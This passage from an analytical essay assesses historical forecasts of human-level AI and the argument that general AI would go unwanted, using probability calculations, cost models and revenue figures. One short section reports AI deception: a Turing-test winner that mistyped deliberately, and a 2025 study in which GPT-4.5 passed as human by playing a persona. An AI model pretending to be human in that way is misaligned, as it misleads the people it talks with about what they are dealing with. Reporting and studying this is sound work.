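| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, though each is small. People working on AGI were the most optimistic, which might reflect their knowledge or might be why they chose the work.

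AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a subtler fault in the comparison with failed forecasts. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2010, all three of the 1980 predictions have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of these failures are ten-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions were. Short predictions fail sooner, so a list of failures always overrepresents them. If such a list has the same mix of short and long predictions as the full set, the forecasters must have changed their habits over time.

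AI Impacts also removed duplicates and survey results from the database, which left 65 predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that forecasters before and after 2000 predicted AI about the same number of years ahead. A person who has no idea when something will happen can reasonably keep giving the same number of years, so this pattern doesn't prove that forecasters learned nothing. The six predictions from before 1980 were all unusually optimistic. People who volunteered a date in public tended to name one about a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys. Failed predictions are therefore a biased sample of what researchers believed, because researchers with a distant date in mind seldom announced it.

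In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but kept the main conclusion that experts cannot date AI well. Experts still contradicted one another, and many had been wrong. Psychologists have also found that people acquire good judgement mainly where they get quick and regular feedback, as chess players do. People forecasting the first human-level AI get no such feedback until it is too late to learn from it.

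Later surveys support Sotala. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That estimate was never very firm, since a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060.

### The odds after fifty years of failure

The strong version needs a way to get from past failures to a probability. The simplest is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. Suppose every trial has the same chance of success, and all values of that chance are equally likely at the outset. After n trials without a success, the chance that the next one also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying these chances over the next m trials cancels most of the terms, and the chance of at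 least one success is

m / (n + m + 1).

By 2006, researchers had tried for fifty years to build human-level AI without success. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success by 2026 at 20/71, or about 28 per cent. That estimate uses Kassan's own evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with calling the quest futile.

The figure depends on how long a trial is. With decades instead of years, there are five failures and two more trials, which gives 2/8, or 25 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, object that the chance of an event cannot depend on how time is divided. Their corrected formula works out the same as the one for Lindy's law and gives 20/(50 + 20), or 28.6 per cent.

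The starting date matters much more. Counting from 1843, when Ada Lovelace published her notes on Charles Babbage's planned computer, gives 11 per cent. Counting from 1990, when Moravec thought AI programs finally began to get more computing power, gives 54 per cent.

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, found a worse problem. Laplace's rule starts with a 50 per cent chance of success on the first trial, so it implies that the Dartmouth group had even odds of building AGI within a year. Davidson compared AI with other ambitious technologies that serious scientists had tried to build, and thought a first-year chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 more reasonable. If the first-year chance is 1/X, the formula becomes

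m / (X + n + m − 1).

| First-year chance | Chance in the first 20 years, seen from 1956 | Chance from 2006 to 2026, after 50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 95% | 28% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 300 | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.9% |

The last two rows count against the strong version of the argument, because someone who thought from the start that AI would be hard learns almost nothing from fifty years without it. Davidson concluded that a very low probability has to come mainly from what a person believed before the research began.

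The same goes for the idea that AI is impossible. Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it was. If they used Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of success assuming AI was possible, fifty years of failure would raise that 10 per cent to 85 per cent. If they instead assumed a first-year chance of 1 in 300, it would rise only to between 11 and 12 per cent. The failures are strong evidence against AI only for someone who had believed the early optimists, and few of the sceptics had believed them.

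Davidson also tried defining trials by effort instead of calendar years. His central estimate for 2021 to 2036 was 4 per cent with calendar years as trials, 8 per cent with growth in researcher-years, and 15 per cent with growth in computing. The last two figures are higher because the number of researchers and the amount of computing were growing quickly, so the same fifteen years would contain many more trials.

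There is no formula for choosing the reference class, the set of past cases that AI belongs with. People pursued both powered flight and perpetual motion for generations, and only flight succeeded. Physics rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has found a law that rules out thinking machines, and the existence of brains suggests that there isn't one. That is a reason to group AI with flight, but it comes from physics and biology rather than from the record of failed predictions.

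### Moravec's explanation

Laplace's rule assumes that every trial has the same chance. Moravec's account does not fit that assumption. He described AI programs as staying at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 while researchers bought cheaper machines. A computer of just under 1 MIPS cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, a 1 MIPS Vax cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, and a Sun workstation of the same speed cost $10,000 a few years later. Moravec wrote that entire careers had passed this way, partly from necessity and partly from a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

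If AI programs failed for lack of computing power, their failures are weak evidence about whether they will succeed with more of it. Thirty years of attempts on the same computing power then amount to little more than one trial. If each doubling of the power available to an AI program counts as a trial, there were about nine trials between 1990 and 1998, and reaching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power would take about 18 more. Laplace's rule then gives an 18/28, or 64 per cent, chance of success by the time computers reach that level. Assuming a 1 in 100 chance of success on the first trial lowers this to 14 per cent. Neither number is very reliable, but they show how much the odds can change when a known cause of failure is about to disappear.

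It is easy to invent an excuse for past failures, so Moravec's explanation needs independent evidence. He had some from chess, where programs ran on the fastest machines and steadily improved. His explanation also implied that AI would still fall far short in 2006, when a good desktop computer ran at about 20,000 MIPS, one five-thousandth of his target. The failures that Kassan listed that year were therefore not evidence against it.

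Slow computers don't explain every failure. Cyc would have failed even on a faster computer, because people still had to type in the facts. Dreyfus's explanation, that researchers were using the wrong kind of program, fits Cyc much better. The two explanations complement each other, because learning programs need a great deal of computing. Each gave a reason to expect better results once the programs or the computers changed, and both had changed by 2012.

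### Forecasts that were too slow

Anyone who concluded from history that AI forecasters are too optimistic would have predicted the past two years badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from a panel that included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). The superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. The experts were more accurate but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

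Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 models would complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with a success rate of 80 per cent. Models reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach 90 billion dollars by the end of the year, and it was 100 billion by July.

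The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such progress, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd himself had given it a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

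Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible way to use a base rate, but the new trend continued, so he predicted slower progress than occurred.

Eighteen months is a short period, and most of these forecasts concerned test scores and sales that were already rising. Forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. People who made bold public claims also did much worse than the panel. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the most prominent predictions by August, and only one had come true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and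 Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Five cases chosen for their prominence prove little, but people remember predictions like these when they say AI is always overhyped.

Even some aggressive forecasts were not far off. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace it described, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. An error of that size is still far smaller than Simon's.

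### Scores at three dates

| | 2012 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise: AI has a long record of failed promises | Pass, with some exaggeration | Pass for human-level AI, but many narrower goals met | Pass for the old promises, but recent forecasts were mostly too slow |
| Modest conclusion: forecasts of AI are unreliable | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Strong conclusion: human-level AI is not coming | Open | Open | Largely fail for intellectual work, open for physical work |

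At all three dates, the history of failed predictions was good support for the modest conclusion but poor support for the strong one. At the start of 2012 the strong conclusion still looked respectable, because nothing had happened to contradict it. By 2020 a program had beaten the best Go players and GPT-3 was writing fluent English, so Kassan's phrase "nothing but promises and failures" no longer described the field, though it was still reasonable to doubt that any of this would lead to general intelligence. Kassan gave no date, so there is no score for timing.

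### Rodney Brooks's version

Brooks has made the best recent case for learning from failed AI predictions. He was an optimist about AI when he built Cog, and he has since taken unusual care to make his scepticism testable. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. For example, he predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

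In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), Rodney Brooks wrote that people see a machine perform one task and assume it has the general competence of a person who can do that task. A program could label a photograph as people playing frisbee, but it could not answer questions about what shape a frisbee is or whether a person can eat one. He also argued that new technology spreads much more slowly than its inventors expect, especially where it has to work with old equipment and unpredictable people. He did not argue that AI is impossible.

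Self-driving cars are his best example. In the 1980s, a van built by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns drove itself along an empty motorway. Thirty years later, several companies were promising driverless cars for everyone by about 2020, and they missed that date by a wide margin. Radiologists are another good example, since hospitals still employ them even though software reads many scans well.

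But Brooks has also underestimated the pace of progress. He expected no large American city to have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up points before 2032, but Waymo opened one to paying passengers in San Francisco in 2023. (Brooks objects that people watching remotely still help the cars.) Models that accept images now easily answer his questions about frisbees. His distinction between performance and competence is still useful, but it is hard to apply to a system that solves previously unsolved problems, because the system cannot have copied the answers.

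His argument about robot hands is stronger. In 2025 he wrote that human hands have about 17,000 touch sensors, while companies were training humanoid robots largely on videos, which don't record touch. He expected such robots to remain clumsy for many years. This is much better than pointing out that earlier robots disappointed people, because he names a cause that engineers can test by collecting touch data and training robots with it.

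## The claim that nobody would want general AI

Brooks's point about touch sensors concerns what engineers can build. Other sceptics thought that even if engineers learned to build general AI, it would fail because hardly anyone would pay for it. Impressive machines have lacked buyers before. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, but only 14 of the planes entered airline service.

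People gave four different reasons for expecting general AI to go unwanted:

- Specialised machines would do each job better or more cheaply, so a general machine would lose in the market.
- People already have general intelligence, and there are plenty of people.
- Imitating a human being is a pointless goal.
- Funders pay only for narrow applications, so nobody will get the money to build a general system.

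There is little evidence that these arguments were common in the 2000s. Nick Szabo stated the market argument most clearly, but in 2011, and the best source for the arguments about people and imitation dates from 1995. Sources from the decade itself contain mostly passing remarks, along with complaints from researchers that hardly anyone was working towards general AI. That neglect was real, but the reasons for it are much less well documented.

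### Imitating a person

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that their field should give up the Turing test. They pointed out that a machine can win Turing's game only by persuading a judge that it is the human and its human opponent is the machine, so it has to hide whatever it does better than people. The winner of the Loebner competition, an annual contest of this kind, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-organised paragraphs. Hayes and Ford said a program that passed would be "an artificial con artist", and compared building one to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

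A 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen supports them. Judges held five-minute written conversations with a person and a language model at the same time. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when its instructions told it to play a particular sort of young person, but only 36 per cent of the time without that role. The model had the same abilities in both cases, and the difference came from pretending to be that sort of person.

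Hayes and Ford also wrote that "a truly human-like program would be nearly useless", but this doesn't count against general AI, because a machine can do the range of work that people do without seeming human. Hawkins made that distinction in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. According to *Chapter 8*, Montana State University's course notes on the book, he expected people to build intelligent machines, though not ones that act human. Hayes and Ford predicted that a machine assembled from AI's various techniques would be extremely fast, superhuman at some things and "curiously inept" at others. That is a good description of language models in 2026, which are far from useless.

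The claim that imitating people was of little use as a method for building AI was also wrong. Language models got most of their general ability from being trained to predict what people wrote. Some customers also want the imitation for its own sake. By 2025, about 20 million people a month were using Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented personalities.

### Competing with people

Hayes and Ford asked what a human-level machine would add, since "there is no shortage of humans" and people can produce more by having children. In 1998, Moravec had raised the same question about using a supercomputer to do one person's thinking.

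Human work is expensive, even if people are plentiful. Employers in the United States spend more than ten trillion dollars a year on pay and benefits, much of it for work that no specialised machine can do. This spending is strong evidence that buyers want general intelligence. The supply of workers also grows slowly, because each person needs about twenty years of upbringing and schooling, whereas a company that has trained a model can run thousands of copies the same afternoon.

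Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the robot Shakey in the 1960s, made paid work the measure of success. In a 2005 article, which Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes at length, he proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Progress towards human-level AI would be the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably:

progress = jobs that machines can do acceptably / all jobs on the list.

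Nilsson took his list from America's Job Bank, a public website with more than 1,500 job titles, and printed a sample of 22, including computer programmer, dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, proofreader, home health aide and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, given that humans do all of these jobs.

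Nilsson's test is hard to pass. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, noticed that people who called Turing's test the wrong goal often demanded something even broader, and Nilsson's proposal is an example. Nine of Nilsson's 22 sample jobs are mainly physical, so a machine that did all the others perfectly would score only 13/22, or 59 per cent. No AI system yet does all 13 without supervision. The score also depends on Nilsson's choice to give every job title the same weight, which makes geographers count for as much as retail salespeople, although there are about two thousand times as many salespeople.

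In September 2025 OpenAI released something close to part of Nilsson's test. Its GDPval benchmark contains work tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing plan. Experienced professionals compare the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at the time did at least as well as the expert in just under half of the comparisons, and by December 2025 OpenAI had reported about 71 per cent on the same measure for GPT-5.2. The benchmark tests tasks rather than whole jobs, because each task came with full instructions and much of a real job is finding out what needs doing.

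People and general machines can also both find work. The Foresight Institute's article uses the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage to explain why. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one, so the machine's owner gains by buying meals from the person. But the law does not guarantee that the person earns enough to live on.

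### Szabo's case for specialised machines

Szabo argued that an all-purpose intelligence goes against how a modern economy works. Economies grow rich by dividing labour ever more finely, and computers had likewise taken over mental work one piece at a time. Machines had mastered arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting, and each of these had grown explosively for a while, but general intelligence had not. If anyone did build a general machine, he expected specialised ones to easily outcompete it.

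He stated the claim most strongly the following year on the forum LessWrong, where he posted as nickLW. He wrote that whenever somebody builds an AGI, it will be "extremely inferior" to the specialised programs of its day at every particular task. He included the task of choosing which program to use, because markets would produce specialised choosers too. He said he was far more confident of this than of the opposite view, but nowhere near highly confident.

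Szabo had a second argument, from the theory of computation. The best-known mathematical model of a general learner is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every possible program that could explain what it has observed. AIXI itself would need infinite computing power. Hutter's limited version considers only programs of up to *l* bits and runs each for up to *t* steps, so one decision takes about

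t × 2ˡ steps.

If *l* is 100 bits, about enough to store a dozen letters of text, there are about 10³⁰ programs to try. Someone who knows what kind of problem they face can skip nearly all of them, so a specialised program may be astronomically faster.

This is correct about AIXI, but nobody built a general system that way. A language model does not try every program, and the computation in each training step grows only in proportion to its number of weights. Szabo had ruled out one design for a general learner and treated the result as covering all of them. He also thought that stores of human knowledge such as Wikipedia were almost meaningless to a computer, so a machine could learn only where programmers had an accurate simulation for it to practise in. This was a reasonable view given most learning programs of 2011, but language models have since learned a great deal from Wikipedia and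 similar text.

Szabo's readers raised better objections than he acknowledged. One said that the market rewards general ability, because Google was trying to answer any question anybody asked, and such a service would obviously be in demand even in a world full of specialised programs. Another pointed out that a general machine only has to earn more than it costs to run, even if some specialised programs outperform it, and that it can use specialised tools itself, as people do without understanding how the tools work. Szabo replied that even covering its costs would be astronomically hard for such a machine.

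The programmer Wei Dai asked why general-purpose humans had taken over so many niches from specialised animals if specialisation is so much better. He suggested that specialised methods win where they exist, but they are hard to invent, so often none exists. Szabo answered this kind of objection by saying that people are really bundles of specialised abilities. That may be true of the brain, but an employer who hires one person still gets all of those abilities together.

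*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* uses a toy model to test Dai's point. The model scores an intelligence on three abilities and multiplies the scores to get its power, which penalises a bad weakness. If (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build, their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised design wins despite the penalty. This result depends entirely on the assumption about effort. If the same effort could produce (20, 20, 20), the general design would win with 8,000. Whether generality is worthwhile therefore depends on how much effort different designs take, and philosophy is of little help in working that out.

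### One general model or many specialised ones

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a specialised system costs 5 million dollars to develop for each task, while a general model costs 1 billion dollars to train and another 1 million to adapt to each task. For *n* tasks, the specialised systems cost 5*n* million dollars and the general model costs (1,000 + *n*) million. The costs are equal at 250 tasks, and beyond that the general model is cheaper.

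A general model is usually larger, so it also costs more to run. If each use costs one cent more, and customers use the model 100 million times for each task, that adds $1 million per task. The totals, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Tasks | Specialised systems | General model, same running cost | General model, one cent more per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 1,050 | 1,100 |
| 250 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,500 |
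| 500 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 1,500 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 |

The last row has about as many tasks as Nilsson's list had jobs. In general, let *F* be the cost of training the general model, *s* the cost of developing one specialised system, *a* the cost of adapting the general model to one task, and *r* its extra running cost for that task. The general model is cheaper when

n > F / (s − a − r),

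provided that *s* is greater than *a* + *r*. Otherwise it never wins, however many tasks there are. At four cents more per use, *r* is 4 million dollars, and the general model loses even with a million tasks. One can also count in *r* whatever customers lose because the general model does the job less well.

Szabo's argument required *a* + *r* to be at least as large as *s* for nearly every task worth doing. That was a reasonable belief in 2011, when *a* was large enough to make generality worthless. Early that year, IBM's question-answering program Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) explained that moving Watson to insurance or a call centre would take extensive reprogramming, and compared this to performing brain surgery on a worker before each new sort of task. One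 hospital, MD Anderson in Texas, spent 62 million dollars trying to adapt Watson to cancer care, then shelved the project.

Language models greatly reduced *a*, because for many tasks a customer only has to describe what they want in a few sentences. This also created demand that the example leaves out. Nobody would develop a $5 million system for a task worth $50,000 a year, but there are many such tasks, and a general model can do them for little more than it costs to run.

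Nilsson (2008), in the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, quoted Turing's remark that nobody needs a separate machine for every job, since a single universal machine can do them all. Programming, which Turing called "office work", replaces the engineering problem of building each machine. Most of the specialised abilities on Szabo's list ended up running on general-purpose computers, which suggests that his history supports the opposing view at least as well as his own. In his favour, somebody still had to write a specialised program for each ability.

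### How general models compare with specialised ones

The philosopher Ben Garfinkel argued for specialisation more cautiously than Szabo. *Does generality pay?* quotes him as saying that it is often easier to make two systems that each do one task than a single system that does both, and easier to make a program that plays one Atari game well than one that plays them all. The post proposed GPT-3 as a test. On that evidence, specialised systems were still better in 2020, but general systems have mostly done better in comparisons since then.

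| Year | Test | General model | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks | GPT-3: 71.8 | Best model trained for the tasks: 89.0 |
| 2023 | Questions about company accounts | GPT-4: 76% | BloombergGPT: 43% |
| 2023 | Medical licensing questions | GPT-4: 90% | Med-PaLM 2: 87% |
| 2024 and 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | Gemini Deep Think (2025): 35 of 42 points | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024): 28 of 42 points |

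None of these comparisons is perfectly fair. GPT-4 was much larger than BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg trained on its own archives. GPT-4's score on the medical questions came from elaborate prompting. The two olympiads had different problems, and Google DeepMind had given Deep Think extra training in mathematics. But customers don't care whether the comparison is fair. The developer of a general model can afford a much larger model because many more customers share the cost, which is the advantage the worked example describes.

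Specialised systems remain ahead in several fields. No language model plays chess nearly as well as Stockfish, a free program that runs on a laptop. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and driverless taxis run on software built for driving. These systems are either used a very large number of times or work with data quite unlike text.

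In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) had predicted that the field would soon return to building general programs, and that these would use specialised ones as tools, much as people do. The return came later than he expected, but the rest describes today's agents fairly well. An agent that needs a strong chess move, for example, can run Stockfish. Szabo was right that the specialised program would be better at its task, but customers buy the general model anyway.

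Small models are a more serious threat to large general models. Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argued in 2025 that most of what an agent does is repetitive and narrow, and that a small model can do it for a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. In the worked example, *r* is large in this case because customers repeat the same task a huge number of times. But the small models are often general too, and developers commonly train them on the output of larger models, so they are partly a by-product of those models.

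### The 2026 case for specialisation

In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, published a more ambitious defence, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that human intelligence isn't general either, since people are good only at the sorts of task that mattered for their survival. Even Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, plays badly by a computer's standards. They want researchers to stop aiming for AGI and instead build systems that can quickly learn to outperform people at any useful task. They think different AIs should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

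The claim rests partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for optimisation in 1997. Averaged over all possible problems, every method does equally well, so a method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others. The theorem is sound, but nearly all of those possible problems are noise that nobody would pay to have solved. The problems people pay to solve have a lot in common, so a model that has learned to read a contract has learned much of what it needs to read a medical record.

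Goldfeder and colleagues have stronger evidence about training. When one network learns several tasks, the tasks can compete for its capacity and make it worse at each, which researchers call negative transfer. Many large models also route each piece of text to a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as specialisation inside a supposedly general model. They have a point about engineering, but developers train all the parts together and sell them as one product, so this specialisation doesn't support the claim that general models would lose in the market.

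The paper accepts Sutton's bitter lesson but treats specialisation as a separate question. A protein system may need less and less built-in knowledge about proteins and still benefit from working only on them. The distinction is useful, and AlphaFold supports it. But the paper disagrees with Nilsson, whom it cites, less than it appears to. In 2005 he called for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, and a system that quickly learns any useful task would fit that description.

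### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, also expected specialised systems to prevail over general ones, though in a different form. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described a future in which people use many AI services, each superhuman at its own task. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* compares these services to physical tools. A human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. Similarly, one service would translate and another would run election campaigns, and the campaign service could not design a rocket.

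The reviewer doubted that this would cover everything. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and people handle them with common sense drawn from many fields. Drexler agreed that buyers would want systems with such broad knowledge, but said these could also be services. The reviewer also expected pressure to build agents, because a system that only offers advice would achieve less than one that acts.

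Drexler was right about how companies would sell AI. Customers rent it by the month or by the token, and they can buy separate products for programming, customer service or legal research. But many of those products use the same general model with different instructions, and that model can also help design a rocket. The reviewer was right about agents, which have become one of the industry's main products.

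### Who would pay to build it

Researchers who wanted general AI in the 2000s had good reason to complain that few others were working on it. Nilsson told students in April 2008 that AI's tools were being used in medicine, geology and business but that little work was going towards human-level AI, and he asked them why. He gave part of his own answer in a passage that Santilli quotes on a web page about the history of AGI research, where he wrote that concern for "respectability" had pushed researchers towards programs that merely aid human thought. Adams and colleagues likewise said that most of the field had settled for narrow systems.

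The situation seemed much the same a decade later. In Axios' *AI researchers are halting work on human-like machines* (2018), Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said that researchers had "pretty much stopped" trying to mirror human thinking and were applying what already existed. The article came out on 3 June, eight days before OpenAI published the first GPT model.

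Moore may well have been right about most researchers, but a few backers were enough to fund work on general AI. DeepMind, which set out to build it, started in 2010 with money from private investors, and Google bought the company in 2014 for several hundred million dollars. OpenAI's founders announced pledges of a billion dollars in 2015, and Microsoft invested another billion in 2019. People who believed that no one would fund general AI described the 2000s fairly well, but they wrongly expected everyone to keep acting like public agencies and cautious companies.

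### What customers bought

In October 2025 OpenAI said that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. This settles the dispute between Szabo and the reader in favor of the reader, who thought people would want a machine that could answer any question.

OpenAI also took in 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rise to newer models and products for businesses. Chip sales show similar demand from the companies building AI. Nvidia's data-centre business brought in 339 million dollars in all of its 2016 financial year and 51 billion in the three months to October 2025, and it has kept growing. Some of those chips run advertising and recommendation systems,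 so the total overstates spending on general AI.

Revenue of this kind doesn't prove that each customer wants generality. A software company that uses a model only to write code is buying a specialised service, and would presumably switch to a cheaper program that wrote code equally well. But the sales do refute the claim that specialised programs would take all such customers away.

Demand also does not guarantee a profit. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability". Its growth has also been uneven. Annualized sales were about 50 billion dollars at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below the company's own projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*,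 2026).

A product can be both popular and unprofitable. If two companies each spend a billion dollars on equally good models, competition may push the price down towards the cost of running them. Customers then benefit, but neither company gets its billion back. A better model also appears within months, so the companies have to keep paying for training, which has cost more every year. The Straits Times lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery.

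The losses would support the no-demand argument only if customers left once prices covered the full cost. Some would, particularly people who use a free version. Investors are betting that enough would stay, since OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors have been wrong about new technology before. Many shareholders in the railway companies of the 1840s were ruined, though passengers kept using the trains.

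### Scoring the four versions

| | Specialised machines would win | People are enough | Imitation is pointless | Nobody would fund it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Pass in 2011, largely fail by 2026 | Fail: people are plentiful but expensive | Largely pass | Pass for most funders of the 2000s |
| Inference | Weak: it depends on the cost of adapting a general machine | Weak: it ignores cheap copies | Fail: a general machine need not seem human | Fail: a few backers are enough |
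| Conclusion | Fail for most work with text, pass in some other fields | Fail | Fail as a claim about general AI | Fail |

None of them came with a date, so there is no score for timing.

Szabo expected specialised programs to make people obsolete "one algorithm at a time", even without general AI. The only work left would be the kind where customers want a person for emotional reasons, such as sport or a nail salon. He thought people could then live on income from shares in the companies that owned the machines, while those without shares would have to do work such as polishing nails until they could afford some. If general models displace most workers instead, people without shares face the same problem, but a worker who retrains for a different office job may also find the same model already doing it.

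## Whether the forecasters with the best dates had the best reasons

Szabo named no year for general AI, and neither did most of the other sceptics. Several believers did, and some of their dates now look good. Vinge expected machines of greater than human intelligence by 2030, Kurzweil expected a machine to pass for a person by 2029, and Shane Legg thought 2025 the most likely year for human-level AI. As of December 2026 it is still too early to call any of them right, but they did better than the people who expected to wait for centuries. A forecaster can arrive at a good date through good reasons, by guessing, or by copying somebody else.

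### Legg's forecast of 2009

Legg reviewed his predictions on his blog every December. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his post for 2009, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the mean of his estimates. He was 90 per cent sure it would come between 2018 and 2036.

He started with the computing power of supercomputers, which had kept growing exponentially for another decade, although people had told him in 2000 that it could not. He expected the growth to continue for one more decade. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

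He then turned to neuroscience, which he was studying in London. The brain appeared to use a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, that computer scientists already knew well. He took this as a hint that reinforcement learning belonged in an AGI. The cortex was much harder to understand, and he expected little help with it from neuroscientists for at least five years, but he thought machine learning would supply a substitute.

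| What Legg expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| A supercomputer at about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 | Near miss: the fastest reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, and Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022 |
| 10²⁰ operations per second before 2030 | Open: AI companies' clusters reach it in low-precision arithmetic, but the fastest machine on the usual benchmark was at 1.8 × 10¹⁸ in late 2025 |
| Computing power would no longer be the obstacle | Largely fail |
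| Scientists would understand the brain's reinforcement learning within ten years | Partly: the main theory survived, but researchers still dispute it |
| Reinforcement learning would be part of an AGI | Largely pass: developers use it to train today's models |
| Research on the cortex would not help AGI for at least five years | Pass |
| Within ten years, machine learning would produce layered models that generate sequences and could do the cortex's job | Pass for the kind of model, fail for the methods he named |

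The last row is the most impressive. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has many layers and generates sequences. None of the methods Legg listed, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis, led directly to it, but he had described the right kind of system when few researchers were looking for one. He also mentioned a paper in which graphics cards made the training of deep belief networks about 100 times faster. He did so nearly three years before a network trained on such cards won the 2012 image-recognition contest.

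Legg's worst mistake was about computing power. He considered the power needed to run a mind, as Moravec had, but not the power needed to train one. Jaguar, the fastest supercomputer of late 2009, performed about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and would have needed more than five years to train GPT-3. Legg also said nothing about training on text, from which language models got most of their knowledge.

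The table cannot be the reason for his date, however, because he wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years. He had learned most of the neuroscience in the previous twelve months, and it made him more precise about a year he had already chosen.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg said he had formed his view after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He had concluded that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, which would give people a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use them. This explanation summarizes what happened very well, and better than anything in the 2009 post. But he gave it after the fact, so hindsight may have improved it.

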